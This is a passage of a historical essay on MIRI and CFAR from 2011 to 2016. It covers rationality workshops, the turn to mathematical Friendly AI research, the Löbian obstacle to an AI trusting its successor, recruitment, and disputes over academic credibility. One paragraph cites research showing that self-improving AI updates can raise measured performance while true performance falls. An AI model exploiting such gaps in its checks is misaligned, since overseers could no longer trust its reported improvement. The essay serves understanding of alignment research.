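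On the last day of the minicamp, participants gave a median answer of 10 out of 10 when asked whether they were glad they had come. The median was 7 for whether their reasoning had improved and 7.5 for whether their lives would go significantly differently. Salamon reported these scores but acknowledged that they were only self-reports. The staff had also given participants and a comparison group a long anonymous survey on topics such as income, anxiety and friendships, and planned to repeat it after a year.

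One reader objected that the comparison group, applicants who had passed the first round of selection but not the last, was not a proper control. The organisers had chosen the participants as the most promising applicants, so they might well have done better over the year without any training. Salamon accepted that this weakened the evidence. The staff had considered choosing at random but wanted the 25 best applicants for their first attempt. They had noted, though, which rejected applicants came closest to getting in. If those people did about as well as the participants a year later, and better than the other rejected applicants, that would suggest the difference came from selection and not from the camp.

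### A separate organisation

The Institute's strategic plan of August 2011 proposed a separate organisation for rationality training, which became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Salamon volunteered in 2011 to work out how to help people think clearly about the danger of AI. CFAR was formally established in July 2011 as the "Feynman Foundation" and took its present name in 2012. The EA Forum lists its founders as Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch.

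The timeline dates the charity's approval for tax exemption to 26 July 2011, but a year later MIRI's newsletter described the approval as recent. American tax authorities can backdate an exemption to the day a charity was set up, which may explain the difference.

MIRI said the split would let it concentrate on research and outreach about the Singularity while CFAR took responsibility for training. CFAR could also teach people who had no interest in AI. It planned to turn findings from cognitive science into techniques for everyday decisions, test their long-term effects with randomised trials, and build a community of tens of thousands of people. In August 2012 it held its first summer programme for high-school students, in Berkeley.

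CFAR's courses were also funded differently. The Institute had paid the expenses of its visiting fellows and Boot Camp students, but the announcement for the 2012 minicamps, *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, asked for $650 for three days or $1,500 for a week, including meals and a bed. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser still taught alongside CFAR's four founders, one of whom was Michael Smith (later known as Valentine). With fees, the training no longer had to be justified by later donations or recruits. Short courses also suited people with jobs, but a weekend gave the staff much less time to see how someone worked than a summer in a shared house.

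By December 2012 the Singularity Institute was calling CFAR "now-separate". CFAR stopped its usual workshops during the pandemic in 2020. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) announced its return after about five years of "hibernation". CFAR's November 2025 workshop was its first full one since 2022. It held another near Austin in January 2026, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, by Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, announced a third for that autumn. CFAR now asks people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality" because it does not want to look like the only one.

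## From outreach to research workshops, 2012–2014

By December 2012 the Singularity Institute had spun off its rationality training and sold the Summit. It had thousands of readers but no Friendly AI research team. In its newsletter that month, Luke Muehlhauser called the next step "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He argued that the community was now large enough to supply qualified researchers, if the Institute could pay them. Several major donors had agreed to match gifts of up to $115,000.

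In the newsletter, the Institute also introduced four new research associates, who worked with it without joining its staff. Marcello Herreshoff had collaborated with Yudkowsky on and off for years, and Mihaly Barasz was a mathematician at Google. Bill Hibbard, who had criticised the Institute's plans in 2003, had just won its $1,000 prize for a paper on preventing unintended behaviour in AI. The fourth, Benja Fallenstein, was a mathematics student in Vienna and the kind of person the Institute had hoped to find through its blogs. Fallenstein had posted on LessWrong about logical uncertainty, the problem of reasoning about mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved.

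### The case for mathematics

In April, MIRI (2013), as the Institute was now called, announced that it would cut back on public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. The decision followed dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. MIRI doubted that more outreach would add much, because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was already doing more of it, the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was about to start, and MIRI could not match the prestige of either university.

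MIRI divided the open problems of Friendly AI into philosophy and mathematics. It classed the problem of working out what people would value if they knew more as philosophy, because nobody could yet state it precisely. MIRI hoped to turn such problems into mathematics eventually, as Claude Shannon had done with information, but it planned to start with problems that were already precise. It also thought mathematicians would be easier to recruit. An argument about the future of AI rests on several assumptions that a listener may reject, but a mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a precise problem and enjoy working on it without sharing MIRI's fears.

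In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that a focus on research had been the goal for "roughly a decade". He was pleased by how quickly mathematics got attention from academics. A draft of MIRI's first result drew a comment within hours from Timothy Gowers, who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

This reasoning weakened part of the case for creating rationalists first. Yudkowsky had believed that future theorists needed to absorb a particular view of the mind before they could help. If a precise problem was enough to interest professionals, the Institute might have reached them years earlier by publishing such problems, but it had few to publish. Muehlhauser later wrote that none of Yudkowsky's main publications on Friendly AI from 2001 to 2008 described an open problem as precisely as the papers of 2013 did.

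Muehlhauser also had his own reasons for the change. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said MIRI needed to start making technical progress because nobody else would. He also expected some insights about strategy to come only from doing the research.

### How the workshops worked

MIRI brought a few mathematicians together for a week at a time to work on a small number of open problems. It tried this from 11 to 17 November 2012 with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Barasz and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley. The main aim was to find out what size of team worked best and whether the problem was tractable. The organisers considered a significant result in one week unlikely, but the four got one, which they thought would be enough for one to three papers.

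The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. The group's result was a partial way around this limit for a system that assigns sentences probabilities instead of truth values. Such a system can describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly.

MIRI held five more workshops in 2013. Muehlhauser described their results in MIRI's review of the year.

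| 2013 | Length | Participants | Topics | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 weeks | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | As many open problems as possible | Progress on probabilistic truth, cooperation between programs, and self-modification |
| July | 1 week | 8 | Logical uncertainty; agents that reason about themselves | Less progress per day than in April; one main result |
| September | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory | New toy problems and some progress on updateless decision theory |
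| November (Oxford) | 1 week | 11 | Same as July | Ideas that the December group developed |
| December | 1 week | 13 | Same as July | Seven short technical reports |

Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials. Seven people came for the first day only, including the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb and the mathematician Nik Weaver. When MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were that they had come, the median answer was 8.5 out of 10.

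The workshops were also a cheap way to look for staff. MIRI expected a workshop with four to eight participants to cost about $5,000, so five would cost about $25,000, less than a third of the $80,000 salary it paid Yudkowsky in 2011. The real cost was probably higher, because most of the workshops were larger than planned. In April, four months after the newsletter, MIRI said that it might not hire any mathematicians that year. It was short of money for salaries, and it wanted to test different groups and formats before committing to anyone.

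### Why an agent cannot trust its successor

Four of the five workshops in 2013 dealt with the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty Löb's theorem creates for an AI approving a rewritten version of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied it through what they called tiling agents, which approve the construction of agents much like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

A hypothetical parent program acts only after proving from its axioms that the action is safe. It is considering building a faster successor with the same axioms and rule. The parent can prove that the successor will take an action only if the axioms prove that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the parent must also prove that the action really is safe, so it needs the principle that whatever the axioms prove is true.

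Logicians write □P for "the axioms prove P", so the parent needs □P → P, or "if the axioms prove P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, a system can prove this only when it can already prove P. To see why, suppose that a system can prove □P → P for some statement P. Using a standard method for making sentences refer to themselves, one can write a sentence L that means "if the axioms prove L, then P is true". The argument then takes four steps:

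1. If the axioms prove L, they also prove □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that the system can describe. L states that P follows from □L, so the axioms prove P as well. The system can go through this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
2. Together with the assumption □P → P, this gives □L → P.
3. But □L → P is what L states, so the system has now proved L.
4. Having proved L, the system can also prove □L, and by step 2 it can then prove P.

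The parent can therefore accept the successor's proof that an action is safe only if it can already prove this without the successor. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". This is a problem because a smarter successor is useful for thinking of actions that the parent has not considered.

One workaround is to give the parent stronger axioms than the successor. Adding the assumption that everything a system proves is true creates a stronger system, which can trust the original. A parent at level 100 could trust a successor at level 99, but each generation could prove less than the one before, and the chain would end after 100 generations. Starting at an infinite level does not help, because any sequence of steps down from it is still finite.

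Fallenstein found a way to keep the axioms the same. They include a number k whose value the system cannot work out, and a parent may rely on its successor's proofs as long as k is greater than zero. Each handover lowers k by one. Someone outside the system can show that k could be arbitrarily large, so the chain is safe for any number of generations. But it is unclear what k would mean to a real agent that believed in it. Another solution in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper worked similarly, but its simplest form required the agent to believe that the standard axioms of set theory contradict one another.

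In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the June 2013 post that introduced the paper, Yudkowsky explained why he wanted proofs. An AI might rewrite itself many times, with the risks adding up. If each of 100 rewrites had an independent 1 per cent chance of ruining the AI's goals, the AI would have only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through them all. Good average results on tests would not remove this risk. A proof adds no new risk at each step, provided that the axioms are true.

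A reader objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any one of them would probably be wasted. The reader thought MIRI would do more good by spreading rationality and building a community, which it had just decided to do less of. Yudkowsky replied that he never justified his work by multiplying a tiny chance of success by a huge benefit. In the post he had compared the problem to chess. He argued that a method for playing perfect chess with unlimited computing power is a long way from a working chess program, but that someone who cannot describe the method has no hope of writing the program.

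The reader was right about the model, because the AI systems that now propose changes to their own code are trained neural networks, which act without waiting for a proof. But somebody still has to decide which changes to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof uses an update that runs the check on itself, then works badly if accepted and well if rejected. Limiting running time and the number of proposals makes a reliable check possible, but only for performance within those limits. Every update in a series can raise this measured performance while true performance falls.

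The Löbian obstacle interested some mathematicians, as MIRI had hoped. In December 2013 Weaver, one of the first-day visitors, responded to it in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. One of his suggestions was to let the successor prove theorems but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

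Abram Demski, who attended the July workshop, was still working on the problem almost twelve years later. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute with noticing that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch some basic results for such agents, though they admit that one depends on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper as a limit on what an AI can certify about its successor, and avoids the need for proof by settling for approximate trust over a limited period.

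Patrick LaVictoire and others at the April workshop showed that Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Two copies of such a program will cooperate. If there is a proof of the statement P, "both cooperate", both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The programs can prove this conditional, □P → P, so by Löb's theorem they can prove P itself. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) covers programs that can search only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

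### 227 applications and two hires

MIRI put an application form for its workshops online in June 2013. By the end of the year it had received 227 serious applications and processed 180 of them. It judged 60 of those applicants promising, and 23 of the 60 attended a workshop that year. MIRI had previously had little or no contact with about half of the 23, though some of them may have been reading LessWrong for years.

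Muehlhauser also counted 35 participants across the five workshops, many of whom came more than once, filling 55 places in total. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Only three were assistant professors or above, and almost all were under 30. Even so, nine mathematicians with doctorates was a clear advance for an organisation whose readers had included only 15 mathematicians among the 1,090 respondents to the 2011 LessWrong survey.

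At the end of 2013 MIRI expected to hire two of the 35 workshop participants. This doesn't give a hiring rate for the 227 people who applied through the application form. The form opened after the April workshop, so some of the 35 never used it, and many of the 227 had not yet heard back or attended a workshop. Fallenstein, one of the two, was already a research associate six months before the form existed.

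MIRI (2014) announced on 13 March that it had hired Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Fallenstein had attended four workshops and contributed to several results, including the work on self-modification and cooperation. Soares was working at Google and did not yet know enough mathematics to take part in a workshop. He studied for eighteen weeks, working through many of the recommended courses MIRI had listed on its website in March 2013, and attended the December workshop. According to *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares*, he received a job offer soon afterwards and wrote a dozen papers in his first year or so, half of them as main author.

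The course list cost MIRI very little, and only about a dozen people contacted the staff about it in 2013. But one person who used it became a researcher, and his case suggests that an able person with a software background could catch up in months. In his 2003 recruitment essay, Yudkowsky had told such people that there might be only a few places for non-geniuses.

At a party that month, Muehlhauser told supporters that they could add an entry to their timelines: "March 2014, MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team." Yudkowsky had appealed for programmers on the SL4 mailing list almost eleven years earlier.

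The newsletter's claim that qualified researchers were ready to hire was therefore only partly right. A year later, at the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time employees, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. Lack of money does not fully explain this, because a gift of about $525,000 from Jed McCaleb in 2013 let MIRI expand its research sooner than Muehlhauser had planned. Fallenstein was already working with the Institute in December 2012, but Soares had not yet learned the mathematics. MIRI also had practical work to do before it could hire widely. In 2013 it won an exemption from the annual limit on American visas for skilled foreign workers and moved to a larger office near the Berkeley campus.

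The size of the community was a poor guide to how much work its members would do. More than 450 people were registered on MIRI's volunteer website in 2013, but together they gave about 25 hours a month, an average of just over three minutes each.

### What Muehlhauser learned

In his review of the year's research, Muehlhauser thought that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined. But he added that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress from 2000 to 2012 than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013. He was disappointed that the workshops had not led more people to do research on their own.

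He wanted more experienced participants who knew the relevant mathematics and were used to writing for journals. The researchers he most hoped to work with often complained that MIRI's work was too informal or took too much effort to follow. But explaining the problems clearly was slow. The paper on tiling agents had taken about two months of researchers' time. For the next problem, Yudkowsky posted his thoughts in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger worked with others to turn them into LessWrong posts. MIRI then hired Bensinger part-time.

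Muehlhauser also decided that MIRI should not worry about having four operations staff for one researcher. Good administrators were easier to find than people who could do the research, so it made sense to hire enough of them to free the researchers from other work. He had handled the logistics for some workshops himself, and later thought he should have delegated them.

Muehlhauser found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described. Work on agents that cooperate with others like themselves went back to 1966, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a speaker at the 2009 Summit, had been publishing on self-improving programs since 2003. Muehlhauser concluded that people who had never thought about Friendly AI could do much of the research if they found it interesting as mathematics or computer science. But he observed that the people who had made by far the most progress were thinking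 about Friendly AI as they worked, and that others could spend all day on something that looked very similar but was of no use to MIRI.

If he was right about the second point, the years of essays had helped produce better researchers. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) said that the people who had contributed most had read the Sequences, and that this seemed to help them. This is weak evidence, because MIRI had found many of its researchers among Yudkowsky's readers, and it did not compare them with equally able mathematicians who had spent as long on the problems without reading him. MIRI nevertheless decided to publish the Sequences as a book, partly for future recruits.

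The plan also relied less on the hope that mathematicians could quickly pick up a precise problem. Newcomers had found it hard to contribute at the workshops and needed better tutorials and more time to think. MIRI therefore held its May 2014 workshop for people who had attended earlier ones. It also invited researchers to visit for a few days at a time to work on problems they already knew.

That was its only research workshop of the year. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) explains that the staff wanted time to write up results and recruit. They published an overview of the research programme and a study guide, and released 14 technical papers and reports. They had released 10 in 2013, but seven of those were unusually short. Muehlhauser said the research programme had still grown more slowly than he wanted, mainly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruitment projects. LaVictoire joined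 in March 2015, bringing the number of full-time technical researchers to four.

### Local groups and summer fellows

On 29 May 2014 MIRI launched MIRIx, which let newcomers who needed more time study closer to home (MIRI, 2014). It paid the expenses of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers who organised their own workshops. A group could spend several days on a research problem, or simply meet to read MIRI's papers, eat snacks and go out to dinner. MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to give a tutorial at the first meeting.

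MIRI used MIRIx partly for recruitment, and said openly that it wanted to find people to hire or invite to its main workshops. By March 2015 there were 14 active groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one meeting. Nick Bostrom, Christiano and the philosopher Toby Ord, none of them newcomers, took part in a MIRIx workshop hosted by FHI. MIRI also began paying especially productive members to do research part-time from home. It had discontinued MIRIx by 2024.

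The MIRI Summer Fellows Program offered more intensive training. CFAR ran the first one for MIRI over three weeks in July 2015. It was free of charge and would go ahead only if CFAR could find at least 14 good participants. CFAR announced it at short notice, and one reader expected most people to have summer plans already. The organisers said they could not have planned such an event a year earlier. AI risk had since become more respectable, and people with strong mathematical backgrounds who would once have been hard to interest were now applying.

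The programme reunited the two kinds of work that the Institute had separated when it created CFAR. *AI Summer Fellows Program* (colm, 2018) describes a course that year in which participants learned CFAR's reasoning techniques and practised research with MIRI's staff. The fifth annual programme, in August 2019, lasted about two weeks at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. It still taught mathematicians and programmers to allow for their own biases, and it included several days of work on MIRI's open problems.

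## Blog readers or professors: the dispute over credibility, 2010–2016

The workshops and summer programmes brought MIRI talented people but very few professors. Since 2010, critics on LessWrong had warned that MIRI was neglecting established researchers and sometimes repelling them. They thought it should first earn a reputation outsiders could recognise. MIRI's leaders mostly thought this would take time that humanity might not have.

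### Friendly critics

In August 2010 a graduate student in pure mathematics, who wrote on LessWrong as multifoliaterose, suggested that the Institute might be making human extinction more likely. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) argues that when people don't believe a speaker, they think less of the claim, and then of everything else the speaker stands for. If someone who warns about existential risk makes a boast that listeners don't believe, they become less willing to think about existential risk. Others then avoid the subject so that nobody will link them with it. This can happen even if the boast is true, because the audience can't check it.

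The example was Yudkowsky's remark about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. He said Michael Vassar would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and Marcello Herreshoff would have the job of recognising "another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up". Multifoliaterose had met able people in graduate school who knew of Yudkowsky, and most of them did not find him credible. The sample was small and informal, but it came from mathematics, where the Institute most needed recruits.

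The post advised donors to withhold money until the staff were more careful about what they said. Carl Shulman thought the Institute had done some harm of this kind, but more good than harm. Vassar, as multifoliaterose understood him, thought people who reacted this way were too irrational to be worth recruiting.

A reply apparently by Yudkowsky, in the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, made a similar argument. He would rather have "a few really good rationalists as allies" than many mediocre ones who did nothing, and he cared mainly about the top 5 per cent of his audience. But multifoliaterose had not found very intelligent people to be much more open to strange ideas than others. If so, an audience that tolerates strange claims is not especially likely to include the best mathematicians, and the Institute was losing some of the people it wanted.

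Another commenter thought the problem went beyond public relations. The commenter argued that people who study epidemics have to justify their claims to peer reviewers and government funders, and that an organisation worried about AI should likewise be in close touch with computer science departments. One reader, however, admired Yudkowsky for openly giving strange-sounding answers when most people would have backed away from them, and would stop listening if he started to hedge like a politician.

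Later that month multifoliaterose went further in *The Importance of Self-Doubt*. A commenter had read Yudkowsky as claiming to be the most important person in human history. Multifoliaterose argued that nobody could reasonably believe this about themselves unless they had already visibly changed humanity's fate, and asked Yudkowsky to deny that he believed it.

One reader replied that whether humanity is in danger, and whether a Friendly AI could save it, have nothing to do with anyone's character. If both are true, the reader argued, even a small contribution to Friendly AI matters more than most people's work. Yudkowsky argued that the only way to find out which problems are critical to Friendly AI is to study it. He said it was ridiculous that almost nobody was doing so, but "blame the world, not me".

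This logic is sound, but it was of little use to outsiders who could not judge the theory and had to rely on the record of the people behind it. Approval from independent experts was valuable evidence to them, and the Institute had very little such approval.

The critic also proposed that the Institute work with existing institutions instead of trying to solve Friendly AI by itself. A research community can do things that its members could not do separately, just as two people can probably get a couch down the stairs when one person almost certainly could not. The reader who had separated the claims saw the benefits but doubted that such collaboration was feasible, because the problem was extremely hard to explain. He also worried that published results might help somebody build an unsafe AI.

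multifoliaterose had urged the Institute to pay more attention to public relations, but soon admitted in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* to having neglected public relations in the later posts. In February 2014 multifoliaterose added a note to the first post, saying that the concerns were legitimate but had mattered less than they seemed and no longer applied to MIRI.

### Karnofsky asks for something impressive

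Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell raised the same issue with the staff in February 2011, in the interview that also covered the cost of the fellows. He accepted many of the Institute's most controversial beliefs, including that an unfriendly AI could end humanity and that a Friendly one would do astronomical good, but he doubted that this team could affect the outcome. If its members had rare insight, he expected them to have achieved something "impressive", which he defined as something many people had tried and few had managed. His examples were patents, publications and commercial products. He thought that aiming for these would also hold the Institute to a standard other than its own intuitions.

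The staff called this a fair view for an outsider. They told Karnofsky that Anna Salamon and Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications, and that Peter de Blanc had submitted a paper to a conference on general AI. Vassar wanted to demonstrate the group's general competence by assembling a panel of recognised experts to make sense of research on confusing subjects such as nutrition. The staff blamed the lack of results partly on changes of direction. Flare, a programming language the Institute had cancelled, might have impressed people if Yudkowsky had not decided it solved the wrong problem.

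The Institute's staff were less willing to develop products, because anything useful for building general AI might help someone build an unfriendly one first. Karnofsky suggested areas he considered harmless, such as speech recognition and translation. The staff's caution looks better now than it did then, because in 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. But the risk was no reason to avoid publishing in general, since the Institute could have proved theorems about decision-making without bringing general AI any closer.

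Some of the Institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that he didn't need to believe in the team, because even a tiny chance of success would justify the cost. Karnofsky and the Institute's staff both rejected this argument, so they agreed that the Institute had to show it was credible, though they disagreed about how urgent that was. When Karnofsky published his doubts in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012, Luke Muehlhauser conceded that most of the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or ones the Institute had not answered in clear writing.

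### Whether to publish in journals

Muehlhauser had himself criticised the Institute before joining it. In March 2011 he posted *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* on LessWrong. He had read about 80 per cent of the literature on machine ethics and thought it had not caught up with Yudkowsky's ideas of 2001. He suspected this was partly the Institute's fault. Unlike almost every other research institute of its age, it had published nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal. He argued that journal papers would reassure donors, make the Institute look less like a cult, and answer common questions without sending people to dozens of blog posts. They would also attract criticism, and some of it would be useful.

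One obstacle was vocabulary. For example, Yudkowsky's 2004 paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposed giving an AI the goals that people would have if they knew more and thought better. It described someone who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense this person wants box B, and Yudkowsky called that their "volition". Philosophers already called it an informed desire and had written a great deal about it.

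Yudkowsky also used "extrapolation" to mean both working out what people would choose if they had the facts, as with the diamond, and working out what they would value if they had grown into different people, who might not care about diamonds. Philosophers rightly distinguish the two, because the second raises much harder questions about whose values should count. An academic style would have improved the thinking here as well as the presentation.

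By April, Muehlhauser had moved to the Bay Area and changed his mind. In *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, he argued that articles on websites seemed to have had more influence than articles in journals, and that journal papers took a lot of time, money and expertise. He also wrote that reviewers were biased and disliked novelty, and that it was easier to influence established academics, as Shulman was doing.

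Some readers defended peer review. One said that reviewers' criticisms usually made a good paper much better. Reviewers also stop authors from misrepresenting opponents or citing only the work that suits them, which helps readers who don't know the field. Another reader pointed out that Grigori Perelman had simply posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online, but Perelman was already a respected mathematician and other experts checked the proof. Someone else suggested that FHI write for journals while the Singularity Institute did other work, which is largely what happened.

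Later in 2011, a LessWrong user called quartz raised the question again, asking what the new executive director would do about the Institute's lack of rigour. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser replied that journals delayed publication by four months to two years and took up dozens of hours with small changes. He said that people trying to solve urgent problems, unlike those seeking tenure, did not have to accept this. He added that the Institute didn't care whether its researchers had doctorates or where they worked.

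Muehlhauser offered the Polymath Project as a model. In 2009 Timothy Gowers posted an unsolved mathematical problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments and solved a harder version of it. Muehlhauser said LessWrong's members had worked on decision theory in the same way. But the example also shows the value of academic standing. Gowers and another participant, Terence Tao, had both won the Fields Medal, which helped attract other able people, and the participants later published the result in a leading mathematics journal.

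The delay was also less of an obstacle than Muehlhauser suggested, because authors can put a paper online while a journal considers it. He did this with "Why We Need Friendly AI", a paper he wrote with Nick Bostrom that went online in 2013 and appeared in a journal early in 2014. The extra hours of work were a more serious problem for an institute with so few writers. Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", with the thinking already done.

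Quartz wanted a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within 15 years, comparable in quality to the standard works on causality and computation. Muehlhauser said he would love to see one, as long as it did not explain how to build dangerous systems. The 15 years ended in late 2026, and MIRI has not produced the book.

Another of his answers suggests he wanted professors more than his remarks about tenure imply. When asked what the Institute would do with $100 million, he said it would argue its case in person to the world's best mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and philosophers, and pay those it persuaded to work together in one building, which it could not afford to do in 2011.

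### The arrogance problem

In January 2012 Muehlhauser asked LessWrong's readers for the worst examples of the Institute's arrogance. He had recently posted a list of ways rationality had improved his life, and some readers had taken it as boasting. A friend told him that mathematicians and Caltech students have a taboo against praising themselves. They expect to judge people by their achievements, so when someone with no technical publications boasts, they take it as a sign that the person doesn't know the field.

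The replies to *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* were blunt. One reader's main suggestion was to produce more formal mathematical results. Another said the estimate of 30 to 40 papers was typical of the advances the Institute had claimed for years but not published. When Muehlhauser cited Yudkowsky's early work on Friendly AI, the Sequences and the Harry Potter novel, a reader replied that outsiders saw an 11-year-old document its own author considered defunct, some "esoteric blog posts", and a rewritten children's story. Someone else had found the novel a very good way to bring up existential risk with people their own age, but only if they had read it.

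The commenter's most telling comparison was between Yudkowsky and Greg Egan, a science fiction writer who had helped John Baez with a paper on quantum gravity. Baez called Egan "incredibly smart" and said working with him made Baez feel like a slacker. The commenter thought academics should be saying such things about Yudkowsky if he was as good as his supporters believed. Egan had won this respect without a university post, by working with academics on a problem they already cared about and showing them what he could do.

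Nobody in the discussion could find where Yudkowsky had supposedly claimed world-class mathematical ability, and the Institute had even considered hiring an advanced tutor for him. Other readers proposed that the staff prove themselves by solving a famous problem in an unrelated field. That would have taken time away from Friendly AI, and they might well have failed. Publishing the work they said they had already done would have been a fairer test.

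### Whether academics could do the work

MIRI distrusted the academic route because it believed that people who did not care about Friendly AI drifted away from the useful questions. This concern was a stronger reason than the inconvenience of journals. Career incentives could cause such drift even in people who took the danger seriously, because a young academic who spends years on a strange subject may not get tenure.

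Yet MIRI's 2013 review listed earlier academic work that touched on every one of MIRI's problems. John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton had written about what people would want under better conditions. Wolfgang Spohn had written about a decision theory similar to Yudkowsky's, and engineers had studied "adjustable autonomy", or how much freedom to give a machine that people do not yet fully trust. Muehlhauser did not think any of this work solved MIRI's problems, but he concluded that academics could accept the subject if MIRI described it in their terms.

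The evidence that motivation mattered was also weak, because the people who cared most about Friendly AI had usually practiced most on MIRI's problems. MIRI also decided what counted as progress, and would have classed a logician's work on a different question as irrelevant even if that question was better.

In October 2013 Karnofsky brought two young Stanford scientists to discuss MIRI's strategy. They were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist (MIRI, 2014). Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI's transcript begins with Karnofsky admitting that the three of them often told one another they couldn't believe what MIRI was doing.

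Steinhardt had a different explanation for why researchers did not respond. In a conversation with Muehlhauser that MIRI (2014) published, he said that cultural distance and poor communication might be bigger obstacles than inferential distance. He would have started with accidents caused by badly engineered software, noted that people increasingly relied on autonomous systems, and asked how to prevent unacceptable errors. This argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion or require readers to study rationality first. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar piece, but said that some people were not excited by that approach. The approach also leaves out why MIRI thought the problem was so urgent, and someone who starts from software errors may never get to superintelligence.

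### Oxford, Puerto Rico and Berkeley

From 2005, FHI gave the subject a home at a leading university. Bostrom, a philosophy professor who could publish with Oxford University Press, used his position to bring in less established people. In 2008 he and Milan Ćirković included two chapters by Yudkowsky in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, then discussed Friendly AI and cited one of the chapters. One chapter in an academic book had thus introduced AI students around the world to Yudkowsky's idea, although the textbook did not set off a wave of research.

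Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, made much the same case as the Institute had. Within weeks Elon Musk had recommended it on Twitter and warned that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates later recommended it too. Neither was an AI researcher, though Musk soon funded work in the field.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute, which held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The organisers wanted AI researchers to talk freely with people worried about superintelligence, so they kept reporters out, whereas the Singularity Summit had let them in. Russell, Musk and the founders of DeepMind attended, along with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Nate Soares from MIRI.

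The open letter that came out of the conference called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading neural network researchers. It was easy to sign because it asked for very little. It said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and did not mention extinction, so signing it did not mean accepting MIRI's argument. But the letter made work on safety respectable, and an attached list of research questions cited several of MIRI's papers.

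Musk then gave $10 million for research. By July 2015 the Future of Life Institute had chosen 37 projects from nearly 300 applications. MIRI received a $250,000 grant, so it was now getting part of its research funding through the academic route.

In August 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He had asked what would happen if AI succeeded long before LessWrong existed, in a section of the 1995 first edition of his textbook. In one of the centre's early projects, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are. The robot has a reason to watch the person and accept correction, because the person's actions are evidence about what it should do.

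LessWrong did not always welcome such work. In *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic*, Hadfield-Menell complains that the community misunderstood the purpose of the idea, then spent more time defending its misinterpretation than trying to understand him. This is one side of a quarrel, but it resembles the Institute's old complaint that academics dismissed Friendly AI without trying to understand it.

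### The 2016 review of MIRI's research

By 2015 MIRI was measuring itself partly by academic standards. Soares, answering questions under the username So8res, joked that its first measure of success was the number of Friendly AIs produced. His serious measures included papers in journals and at conferences, with prestigious conferences counted separately. He also thought MIRI had played "a pretty big role" in getting the world to notice the problem.

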